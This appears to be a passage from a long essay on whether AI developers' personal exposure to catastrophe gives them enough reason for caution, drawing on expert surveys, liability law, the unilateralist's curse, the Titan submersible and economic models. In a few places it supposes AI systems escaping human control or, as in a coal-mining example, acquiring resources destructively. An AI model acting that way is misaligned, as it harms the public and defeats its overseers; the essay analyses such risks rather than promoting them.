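MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who were more pessimistic. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under current practice. Three independent risks of 10% each would give a 27% chance of at least one catastrophe. The estimates are higher partly because the panel also counted harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, and because its members work on AI risk. A million deaths or $100 billion in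 losses was enough to count as catastrophic, and an event on that scale would leave nearly everyone alive, including developers.

### What the survivors would live through

In an engineered pandemic, someone would use AI to design or spread a virus more dangerous than any natural one. The virus could infect a chief executive as readily as a cleaner, but the executive could avoid exposure more easily by working from home for a year, which a cleaner usually can't do.

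The institute's forecasters most often said that a major harm event might come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. They cited military systems next most often, and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often still. A long power failure would kill hospital patients and people without clean water well before it killed people with generators and ample stored supplies.

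If AI caused a mass loss of income, developers would gain while everyone else lost. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a salesman offering a microwave that cooks perfectly but paralyses its owners, so that they can never work again and must live on welfare. He thinks AI companies are making a slightly milder version of this offer. Part of the wages that employers stopped paying would become revenue for the companies whose systems did the work instead.

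If a small group used its control of powerful AI to rule, the group would benefit from an outcome that was catastrophic for the people under it. Smith worries about a superintelligence that obeys Elon Musk or the Chinese Communist Party. The institute's median expert, asked to assume rapid progress, saw roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Some panelists argued that AI strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. That forecast concerns governments, not companies, but one of the MIT experts said that those developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their power hard to reverse.

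Most developers would gain nothing from such a regime. If a handful of leaders seized control, their engineers and shareholders would become subjects like everyone else. If a government took the system from the company, the leaders would become subjects too. For the few who might rule, however, the outcome would count toward *G*, the gains from success, even though the public would count it as a loss, so their wish to survive gives them no reason to prevent it.

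*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper behind the MIT survey, lists five risks that the panel judged would still have a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe even if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. They include weapons and cyberattacks, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

### When survivors have shared the risk

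A developer who survives a disaster may have been as exposed to it as anyone else. Suppose a pandemic kills one person in ten at random. Most developers and most bus drivers will survive, and beforehand each of them faces the same 10% chance of death. A selfish developer would weigh the deaths as any other person would, because his share of the expected loss is still one in eight billion.

That equality does not hold if developers are better protected than other people, keep their gains after surviving, or do not pay for most of the damage.

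Suppose a project carries a 5% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and a separate 1% chance of extinction. An average person's chance of dying is 1.5%, made up of 0.5% from the lesser disaster (5% × 10%) and 1% from extinction. Perfect shelter from the lesser disaster would reduce the total to 1%, and a shelter that works half the time would reduce it to 1.25%.

Perfect shelter therefore removes only a third of the danger. On the 2022 experts' figures, if each survivable catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the average person's risk would be 3.9% and the sheltered person's 3%, a reduction of less than a quarter. Extinction accounts for most of the risk because it kills everyone, whereas each person has a nine-in-ten chance of surviving the lesser disaster. A sheltered developer would still have most of the ordinary person's reason to fear for his life, but he would have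 much less of it if the lesser disaster were deadlier. If it killed half of humanity, the average person in the example would face a 3.5% risk of death and the sheltered person 1%.

Protection also affects which dangers a developer tries to prevent. Suppose the developer can afford only one of two safety measures. One would prevent the lesser disaster altogether, and the other would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.8%.

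| Measure | Average person's risk of death | Fully sheltered person's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Prevent the lesser disaster | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Cut extinction risk to 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

An average person would choose to prevent the disaster, which does nothing for the sheltered developer, and he would spend the money on extinction. He might work hard on safety and take real pride in it, yet neglect the danger that most threatens the people outside his shelter. (Somebody who gives great weight to future generations might make the same choice as the developer, for a better reason.)

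### Supplies, land and a bunker

Some technology leaders have prepared for disasters that other people might not survive. In 2016, a year after he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, water, gas masks and a large piece of land in Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to. Fortune (2023) reports that the scenarios he discussed with friends included man-made viruses and AI uprisings. Smith comments that most human beings have no land in Big Sur. Peter Thiel, a technology investor, acquired a 477-acre former sheep station in New Zealand, which the Pulitzer Center describes as an apocalypse retreat.

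Altman played the matter down at the time, writing to Business Insider that most of his friends did not expect the world to end and saw only "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for". The outlet considered his preparations more of a hobby than serious business.

Ilya Sutskever raised the idea of a bunker with OpenAI staff in 2023, when he was the company's chief scientist, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which The Atlantic excerpted. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025), which recounts her reporting, quotes him as saying, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can reason at least as well as a person. He added that going into the bunker would be optional. The idea of a bunker was new to at least one researcher, who interrupted him to ask, "the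 bunker?", according to an extract on Slashdot.

Sutskever thought his scientists would need protection because governments would badly want the technology, not because a machine would try to kill everyone. It is hard to know how literally he meant the plan. Hetzner and Ivanova describe a plan rather than a finished building, and one researcher who was present said that Sutskever belonged to a group who expected AGI to bring about "a rapture". Still, a struggle between governments over AGI would endanger a great many people, and his plan covered only the people who had built the technology.

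This is weak evidence that shelters make developers reckless. Nobody has shown that Altman's supplies or Sutskever's plan changed a decision about a model. The shelters also may not work. Gas masks and antibiotics could help someone through a few bad weeks, but land in Big Sur is useful only if its owner can reach it, keep it supplied and defend it. An owner who needs to fly there also depends on a pilot, who may put his own family first. A bunker would probably be worthless against a hostile superintelligence.

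A shelter can change a developer's incentives even if it wouldn't work, as long as he believes it would. That false sense of safety would make him less careful, and if the shelter failed, he would suffer along with the public. Ordinary wealth probably matters more than bunkers. Savings, a second home, good doctors and a job that can move online help in many disasters, and far more AI employees have these than have a private refuge.

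### Fortunes that survive a disaster

Extinction would make a founder's fortune worthless, but after a lesser disaster he might still have it, including the money he has already taken out of the company. Each Anthropic co-founder received about $280 million before tax for shares in the public offering, and would not lose that money if the company later went bankrupt.

The usual objection, which can be surprisingly strong, is that wealth depends on a working society. Money is a claim on other people's work, so it buys very little when the banks are shut and nobody is delivering food. Shares in an AI company would be worth even less. On this view, a founder has more to lose from a collapse than almost anyone.

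Suppose the developer for whom success is worth half as much as his own life (a *G* of 0.5) has perfect shelter. If the lesser disaster would wipe out everything he had gained, a 5% chance of it gives him an expected loss of 5% × 0.5, or 0.025 of the value of his life. A typical person with a *G* of 0.05 and no shelter would lose that gain in the disaster and also have a one-in-ten chance of dying. Her expected loss is 5% × (0.05 + 0.1), or 0.0075, leaving aside the hardship of living through it. The sheltered developer has more than three times as much at stake. If his gains would survive, however, he has nothing at stake, so his exposure depends more on whether his gains last than on whether his shelter works.

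Developers' wealth would probably not survive a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, but it could easily survive a smaller one. American share prices fell by about a third early in the coronavirus pandemic and had recovered by August 2020, while people were still dying. Developers' wealth could also survive mass unemployment or authoritarian rule, because factories could produce more than ever and the owners could keep their claims on the output. So the objection that developers share the risk is strongest in a general collapse and very weak in cases where they profit from other people's losses.

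### Damage beyond a company's means

Courts can make survivors pay, which is impossible after an extinction. In principle this should restore the incentive that the chemical plant lacked.

Friedman, a law student who proposes new liability rules for AI, explains why liability fails for the largest disasters. A company cannot pay more than it has, so the victims bear the rest of the damages. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, which is more than Anthropic raised in its listing. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, over ten times Anthropic's entire value at the offer price, and that value would fall steeply if people knew that the company had caused a pandemic.

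Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $16 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $160 billion. Lawsuits could take at most everything the company owns, so its own expected loss is only $15 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on a precaution worth $160 billion to the public. Its incentive would be the same if the possible damage were $50 trillion, because it can't lose more than it is worth.

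Liability deters developers best from harm that their company can afford to pay for, and fear of death deters them best from harm that nobody would survive. Neither works as well against a disaster that costs several trillion dollars and kills a few million people, because the company could not pay for the damage and its leaders would have little reason to fear for their own lives.

Friedman proposes making the other leading AI companies pay whatever the liable company cannot, with the riskiest contributing the most. This would give them a financial reason to watch one another. Because companies might grow careless if they expected rivals to cover their debts, he suggests that the others should normally pay only after the liable company has run out of money. He concedes that the scheme depends on courts finding companies liable. That could be difficult if a terrorist had misused a model,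 or if several companies' systems had failed together. The industry as a whole might also struggle to pay $16 trillion.

Individual developers face some penalties that a company does not. A founder who causes a survivable disaster can expect disgrace, and a prosecutor could try to send him to prison, a threat that his wealth does not reduce. But a shareholder normally risks only the value of his shares, and a criminal case usually requires proof that a particular person acted recklessly or with intent. Prosecution is weakest against anyone who has used AI to take control of the state, since he would also control the prosecutors.

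Experts in the MIT survey similarly judged AI users and the public to be most vulnerable to the risks, but gave the main responsibility for prevention to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. MIT points out that this split is normal in dangerous industries. For example, passengers are more exposed to a plane crash than the engineers who designed the plane. Aviation relies on compulsory standards, inspectors and liability rather than on the engineers' willingness to fly, and MIT considers the equivalent safeguards for AI to be immature or missing.

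### Harm after today's leaders have died

Developers can also escape a disaster if it happens late enough. AI Impacts gives the example of a system that tries to mine as much coal as possible. For years, it could be very useful to the people running a mining company, but it could ruin them or their successors if it eventually acquired enough resources and control to mine on a destructive scale.

The institute's median expert gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, so about half of the risk comes after 2050. A company leader who is 45 now would be 69 in 2050 and 119 in 2100. This delay weakens the shared-exposure argument even for extinction, because hardly anyone who runs an AI company today would still be alive in 2100.

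Delay alone does not distinguish developers from other people their age. A 45-year-old plumber is as sure to escape a disaster in 2100 as a 45-year-old chief executive, though they differ in what they receive in the meantime. Both differ from a five-year-old, who would be 79 in 2100 and has no say in what either of them does. Having young children would give the chief executive a stake in that year, but it would give the plumber one too.

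## Developers may judge the risk differently from others

Developers would die along with everyone else in an extinction, which gives them a motive to prevent it, but the strength of that motive depends on how likely they believe extinction is. Similarly, a family asleep above a leaking boiler wants to live, but carbon monoxide has no smell, so they need a detector to know it is there.

A developer's estimate of *p* can be wrong. If the true probability of extinction is 40%, the developer with a *G* of 0.5, who stops at 33%, will stop when he knows the true figure but go ahead when he thinks it is 10%. Relative to what he would lose in extinction, he then expects a gain of about a third but actually faces an expected loss of a tenth. He fears death just as much in both cases. Barnett allowed for such errors when he described the danger as a knowledge problem.

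Developers might think the danger smaller than other people do. They might also agree with other people and be wrong along with them.

### Estimates from inside and outside the companies

Developers who publicly put a number on the risk tend to give a high one. Hubinger's "over 10%" is his personal view, not Anthropic's, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, but colleagues elsewhere have said similar things. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with current and former staff of the leading companies. In SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, a number he considers absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compares it to a coin toss. Marcus Williams of OpenAI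 put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

AI Impacts put the question to a much wider group of researchers in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian summary, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports a median of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" (quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). On public opinion, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News.

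| Who | When | What they were judging | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
| Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | Human extinction | At least 10% |
| Irving, formerly OpenAI and DeepMind | 2026 | Human extinction, no period stated | About 50% |
| Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
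| Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Hinton, independent | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly lasting and severe loss of human power | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts in the forecasting tournament | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 because of AI | Median 3% |
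| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | The same | Median 0.38% |
| American adults (YouGov) | October 2025 | AI will destroy humanity | 53% call it somewhat or very likely |

Most of these answers cannot be ranked because their definitions differ, and the 53% is a share of people, not a probability. Someone who ticked "somewhat likely" may have meant 20% or 60%. Hubinger's figure can still be compared with the tournament's. If AI kills everyone by 2036, there will be fewer than 5,000 people in 2100, so his estimate for the longer period must be at least as high as his estimate for 2036. His estimate for the longer period is therefore more than three times the tournament experts' median and more than 26 times the superforecasters'.

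These figures don't support the suspicion that developers think the danger is smaller than outsiders do, but they are weak evidence about the typical developer. Palisade's organisers admit that they approached people through their own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The AI Impacts survey has a different sampling problem. It invited researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences, and about a tenth of them replied. Staff of the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Both samples may miss engineers who work on chip performance, dismiss the whole subject and never give interviews.

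The choice of respondents can greatly affect the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked people who had come to a talk at Harvard nearly the same question as the one put to researchers in 2023. Their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The wording and dates differed slightly, but most people who attend a talk on AI risk are presumably already worried about it.

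### How little evidence there is

The technology newsletter Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork that only looks like mathematics. Hinton partly agrees: he endorsed a figure of 10%, but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it." Insurers can price house fires because houses burn down every day, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of how often one goes wrong. Axios observes that people inside a laboratory can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

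The spread of answers fits this description. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of forecasts for extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even excluding seven people who answered zero. The way a survey frames its questions may also affect the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised AI Impacts' 2023 survey for using framing that encouraged alarm. In another study, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Portfolio rightly says that this does not refute the 10% median, since a person can take a remote disaster seriously and still worry more about something else.

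When evidence about a danger is weak, any single estimate of it is easy to dispute, but the danger may still be large. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Someone who gave those two possibilities equal weight and went by expected value would act as if the risk were 27.5%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that no objective probability is available, but that subjective estimates still have to inform decisions because people must decide something.

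One of the better replies in defense of the shared-exposure argument is that a person who might die has a selfish reason to reduce this uncertainty. Take the developer with a *G* of 0.5, and suppose he thinks the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 50%. If he has to decide now, he uses the average, 27.5%, which is below his threshold, so he goes ahead with an expected gain of about 0.09 of what extinction would take from him. If he could learn the answer first, he would go ahead only in the 5% case, and his expected gain would rise to 0.21. He should be willing to give up as much as the difference, roughly an eighth of everything he has to lose, for research that settled the question. Exposure can thus make developers want more knowledge as well as more caution, and 72% of the researchers in the 2024 survey did want more safety research.

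But the research must be able to produce an answer before the developer acts. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that as AI overtakes people at more tasks, "it is becoming increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable it is". If Pachocki is right, the developer could become more uncertain while paying for research to reduce that uncertainty.

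Outsiders who treat a developer's willingness to continue as evidence that the danger is tolerable are relying, at best, on his private estimate of the risk. If that estimate is a guess, his willingness to risk his life shows only that he sincerely believes it.

### Optimists are likelier to build

People who think a project is too dangerous tend not to start it, so those who start it are, on average, the ones who judged it safest. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that this can cause harm even when everyone has good motives. The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several actors can carry out a project alone and the result affects them all.

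Suppose a project would do harm, but nobody can see its value directly. Each actor independently estimates the value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The errors follow a bell curve, and the true harm equals one standard deviation, a common measure of how far the errors spread. An actor goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. A lone actor therefore holds back 84% of the time. The chance that five actors all hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so at least one goes ahead in the other 58% of cases.

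| Number of actors | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

This calculation does not depend on selfishness. Even if all five actors cared equally about every person alive, expected to die with them if things went wrong and had identical gains, the harmful project would still go ahead more often than not, because the decision would fall to whichever actor was most overoptimistic. This is why step 3 of the shared-exposure argument needs equal beliefs.

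The 58% figure depends on the errors being independent. AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, as Coxon did, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, at least one of five would go ahead about 41% of the time, and if all five always made the same error, the figure would fall back to 16%. The lower probability is not very reassuring, because when the shared error is optimistic, all five go ahead and none is left to object.

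The actors could also protect themselves. If the five voted and went ahead only with a majority, the harmful project would proceed just 3% of the time. Or each could go ahead only when the project looked beneficial by at least 0.8 of a standard deviation, which would bring the group's error rate back to about 16%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a similar safeguard, a principle of conformity under which each actor gives weight to what the others have concluded. A developer who wants to live has good reason to adopt it, and before going ahead should ask why other competent people who judged the same project decided not to.

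It is harder to establish whether selection of this kind shaped today's AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It site that it did. They write that some people feared in 2015 that controlling a superintelligence would be difficult in the way that launching a rocket is, and that "None of them founded OpenAI." Their argument is more than speculation because they spoke to many of the eventual founders beforehand, but they were also trying to talk those founders out of it, so they are not neutral witnesses.

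However, AI companies also include people who take the risk seriously. Shortly before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI does not admit only optimists either, since Paul Christiano, who used to lead its alignment work, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. Axios quotes him as expecting people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment. Some of the most worried people resign, as Jeffrey Ladish and Coxon did, but others stay. Ladish left Anthropic because he thought that AI development needed real government oversight, according to SMARTmania, whereas Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk.

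### Explaining a danger away

Rationalisation changes people's opinions, whereas selection works on differences of opinion that already exist. The commenter on LessWrong had imagined a king who must take the same vaccine as his subjects. Pace replied that this example was too easy, because nobody would adopt a medicine that killed every patient within a week. He proposed instead a vaccine that harms one person in ten and helps nobody, or one that kills only after ten years, with a neighbouring country offering the king a very good financial deal to accept it. Pace thought this would easily be enough for someone to persuade himself that the vaccine was good.

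On this view, the outcome depends on how badly someone needs a justification, how easily he can find one and how hard circumstances push him towards it, rather than on the size of the stakes. Pace described how an AI developer might find one. He could talk mostly to people interested in what AI can do now, which is largely beneficial, and dismiss the rest as science fiction. He could avoid serious critics, since arguing with them might make him think of quitting. And he could dwell on his competitors' recklessness, comparing his chances with theirs without asking whether either's are good.

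Pace's real-world example was the pandemic, when many governments adopted policies that he thought prolonged it. The politicians responsible lived in the same countries and had families there, but this did not deter them.

The commenter was not convinced. He argued that a selfish ruler might persuade himself that a vaccine harming one in ten people was good for him, but would find it much harder to believe that it was good in general. He also argued that politicians seldom die from their own policies, so those policies add negligible danger to each of them, whereas an unsafe superintelligence would add a great deal. He conceded that the prospect of glory can lead people to rationalise.

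His argument about the examples is the stronger one. The politicians faced a slightly higher chance of illness, and the ruler in Pace's altered story will probably be among the nine in ten people who are not harmed by the vaccine. Neither faces the odds of death that Hubinger describes. The delayed poison is a closer parallel because it would kill the ruler too, and people do discount deaths that are ten years away, as smokers do.

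Pace's mechanism can hold even without his examples, because developers stand to gain more than the public. The larger gain gives them a stronger motive for self-deception and also means they need less of it. Suppose an honest look at the evidence would lead anyone to a 40% risk of extinction. A developer with a threshold of 33% would need to lower that estimate by only seven points to carry on, while a member of the public with a threshold of 4.8% would need to lower it by more than 35.

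The developers who publicly put the risk at 10% or 50% have evidently not explained the danger away. If they are rationalising, it is most plausibly about how much good they do by staying. Nanda's belief that his work reduces the risk may well be true, but it is also convenient for someone in his job and very hard for him to test. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

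### Getting used to the odds

Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI researchers casually compare their p(doom) numbers, and that after enough of these conversations a one-in-ten chance of human extinction starts to sound ordinary. They contrast this with bridge engineers, who generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below one in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei once put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and added that this left a 75 to 90% chance of everything going fine. Yudkowsky and Soares see his calm as a sign that he has grown used to such odds.

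Their best evidence comes from anaesthesia. From the 1950s, it killed between one and ten in every 10,000 patients, and the rate barely changed for more than two decades. It fell about a hundredfold after anaesthetists adopted simple monitoring standards. They could have done this much earlier, but the old rate had looked good compared with the risks of surgery, and they had come to regard each death as bad luck. This supports the claim that competent professionals can grow used to a needlessly high risk, but it is less useful against the shared-exposure argument because the patients bore the risk, not the anaesthetists.

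Yudkowsky and Soares also think that developers are too optimistic. Founders of new companies tend to overrate their chances, since people who judge their chances realistically are less likely to start one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses engineers' letters of warning and says that there is at most a 20% chance of running into trouble. Nobody would believe him, and they argue that an AI company's estimate of 20% deserves no more trust.

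This argument is sound but incomplete, because optimism can push an estimate in either direction. Hubinger's figure, for example, depends on how likely someone is to build a superintelligence within ten years and how likely people are to then fail to control it. A developer who overrates his ability to control it will make his estimate of the danger too low. If he also overrates how quickly he can build it, that error will push his ten-year estimate up. The common tendency to underestimate how long a project will take could therefore be inflating some of the numbers in the table.

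Yudkowsky and Soares lastly suggest that some developers do not quite believe what they say. People can state a probability in public and still never expect it to happen to them. In 2015 Altman predicted that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone who was really picturing his friends' children dead could joke like that. Their explanation is plausible, and it resembles Coxon's remark that many at OpenAI have not internalised the stakes. Ordinary people seem to do something similar. In the YouGov survey that found 53% expecting AI to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But developers can hardly say anything to refute the theory, because denying the danger can be put down to delusion and acknowledging it to a belief they do not feel. Conduct is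 a better test, so Coxon's unvested shares are stronger evidence here than public posts.

To show that people do destroy themselves in this way, Yudkowsky and Soares list inventors whose work injured them. Max Valier, an Austrian who built a rocket car, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, disputed the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, smoked, and died of colon cancer. Fisher's case is weaker than the others because long-term smokers get colon cancer only 39% more often than non-smokers, which implies about a 28% chance that smoking caused his.

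Examples picked because they ended badly show that exposure can fail to protect people, but not how often it fails. To find out how often, someone would have to count all the inventors who risked their own lives, including those who took care and came to no harm. Jonas Salk, much like the king in the story, gave his polio vaccine to himself, his wife and their three sons before the large trials began, and the vaccine worked.

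### The Titan submersible

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. The pilot, Stockton Rush, was the chief executive of OceanGate, the company that had designed and operated the vessel.

Most builders of deep-diving submersibles make the pressure hull from steel or titanium. Rush used carbon fibre for the main cylinder. Carbon fibre is light and strong, but its layers can separate under repeated pressure without any sign on the surface. Builders normally guard against hidden faults through classification, in which an independent body such as DNV reviews the design, inspects the construction and checks the finished vessel at intervals. OceanGate never had Titan classed. It argued in public that operators cause most marine accidents and that briefing outside reviewers on each new idea would hold back innovation.

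Rush had plenty of warning. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote an inspection report listing defects and urged the company to have the hull scanned. OceanGate fired him. It planned to rely instead on acoustic sensors to detect the hull beginning to fail, and Lochridge objected that these might give only milliseconds of notice. Two months later, more than three dozen people from the industry warned Rush in a letter that his experimental approach could end in catastrophe, and asked him to use an outside classification body. When a submersible expert pressed him privately, Rush replied that he had heard too often that he was going to kill someone, and took it as "a serious personal insult".

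The hull also showed physical signs of trouble. The first hull cracked after test dives, and OceanGate replaced it. In July 2022 people aboard Titan heard a loud bang as it came up from the Titanic, and sensors afterwards recorded a change in how the second hull behaved under pressure. OceanGate kept using Titan, and left it outdoors through the Canadian winter before the next season's dives.

The US Coast Guard published its investigation in August 2025 and called the deaths preventable. The investigators mainly blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. They found that the company should have analysed the 2022 sensor data and acted on it. They also found that it had used intimidation and its good reputation to avoid scrutiny, and that its workplace culture discouraged employees from raising concerns. They faulted weak regulation of new kinds of vessel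 and a whistleblower system that had failed Lochridge. They concluded that Rush's negligence had contributed to the other four deaths and that he might have faced criminal charges had he survived.

Rush was as exposed to the danger as anyone can be, so he had a strong reason to check the hull. Specialists told him how to do it, and he could have paid for the inspection. He seems to have believed the vessel was safe, and each safe return from the Titanic must have strengthened that belief. By dismissing Lochridge, the company also lost one of the people best placed to change Rush's mind.

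Victor Vescovo, an American investor, also risked his life in his own submersible, but he had it certified by DNV. He commissioned the vessel and dived in it to the deepest point of each of the five oceans in 2018 and 2019. Both men presumably wanted to survive about equally, so that wish cannot explain why Vescovo obtained the inspection and the other owner refused it.

Titan is an imperfect analogy for AI. Rush denied the danger, whereas Hubinger and Irving state it openly, so his case does little to explain people who put the risk at 10% or 50% and carry on. The rest of the industry also survived OceanGate's failure and can use the Coast Guard's report to build better hulls. Finally, Rush turned down expert knowledge he could have bought. Engineers know how to test a pressure hull, but nobody knows how to inspect a superintelligence to DNV's standard.

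## The same odds can be acceptable to one person and not to another

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of extinction, and success would bring everyone the same income and medicines, people could still disagree about whether to go ahead. A doubled income means little to someone who already has everything she wants. A woman of 85 has fewer years to lose than her granddaughter. Some people also dislike gambling, however attractive the prize. All these differences affect a person's acceptance threshold.

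### What unlimited wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) calculated how large an extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his model, AI either kills everyone at once or raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year. He assumes that 1% of people die each year and that a year of life is worth roughly $250,000, six times the roughly $40,000 an average American consumes in a year.

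The highest extinction risk worth taking depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of her next dollar. When γ is 2, the next dollar is worth a quarter as much, and when γ is 3, an eighth. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for three prizes.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
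|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because welfare in the model has an upper limit. A year's welfare is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is a person's consumption as a multiple of today's American average. An average American therefore has a welfare of 6, and no amount of money can take her above 7. Unlimited wealth would improve her life by a sixth, which on its own would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would give her half of that improvement anyway, once later years are discounted, which halves the threshold. When γ is 1 or less, welfare has no upper limit, and any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for unlimited wealth, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

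In a simpler version of the model, people choose how many years to run the AI, and each year brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction. At first a year of life is worth six years' consumption to them, so the 1% risk costs them 6% of consumption, less than the 10% they gain. As they grow richer, their lives become more valuable, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, and they end up 55 times richer after running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it costs 12% of consumption at first, so they should never begin. Jones says that he made up both yearly risks, so the example mainly shows how much a small change in them matters.

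Jones also points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because they have more to gain from higher consumption. With a γ of 2, the highest risk a person would accept for unlimited wealth is inversely proportional to their present consumption. Someone who consumes half the American average would accept a risk of up to 14%, while someone who consumes ten times the average would accept at most 0.7%. This is a further reason to doubt that founders gamble with extinction to live more luxuriously.

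Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar method and reach a much more cautious answer. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of 5% to 40% after AI has taken over economic decisions. If growth rises to 10% and people discount the future by 1% a year, a representative person with a γ of 1 would accept a 40% risk of immediate extinction. With a γ of 2, she would accept a risk of only about one in 170,000. They also ask how long extinction would have to be delayed for the faster growth to be worthwhile if extinction were certain. At 30% growth, a person with a γ of 1 would need at least 85 years, and a person with a γ of 2 would need almost 1,200. They conclude that a representative person would spend heavily on making AI safer and would sometimes prefer not to build it at all.

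The one-in-170,000 figure rests on a doubtful assumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year. With a γ of 2, such a person already has 99.998% of the greatest possible welfare, so AI can add almost nothing. In Jones's model, the average American has six-sevenths of it, because he sets her consumption at only seven times the level at which life stops being worth living. If Growiec and Prettner had used seven, their threshold would have been about 4%, close to his 4.9%. Both models would then imply that people with a γ of 2 or more should refuse the 10% risk that several developers have described, if greater wealth were the only benefit.

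### Years to gain and years to lose

In Jones's model, the prospect of a longer life raises the extinction risk a person would accept. When γ is 2, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. This is because the value of extra consumption has a ceiling, while an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year, apart from discounting.

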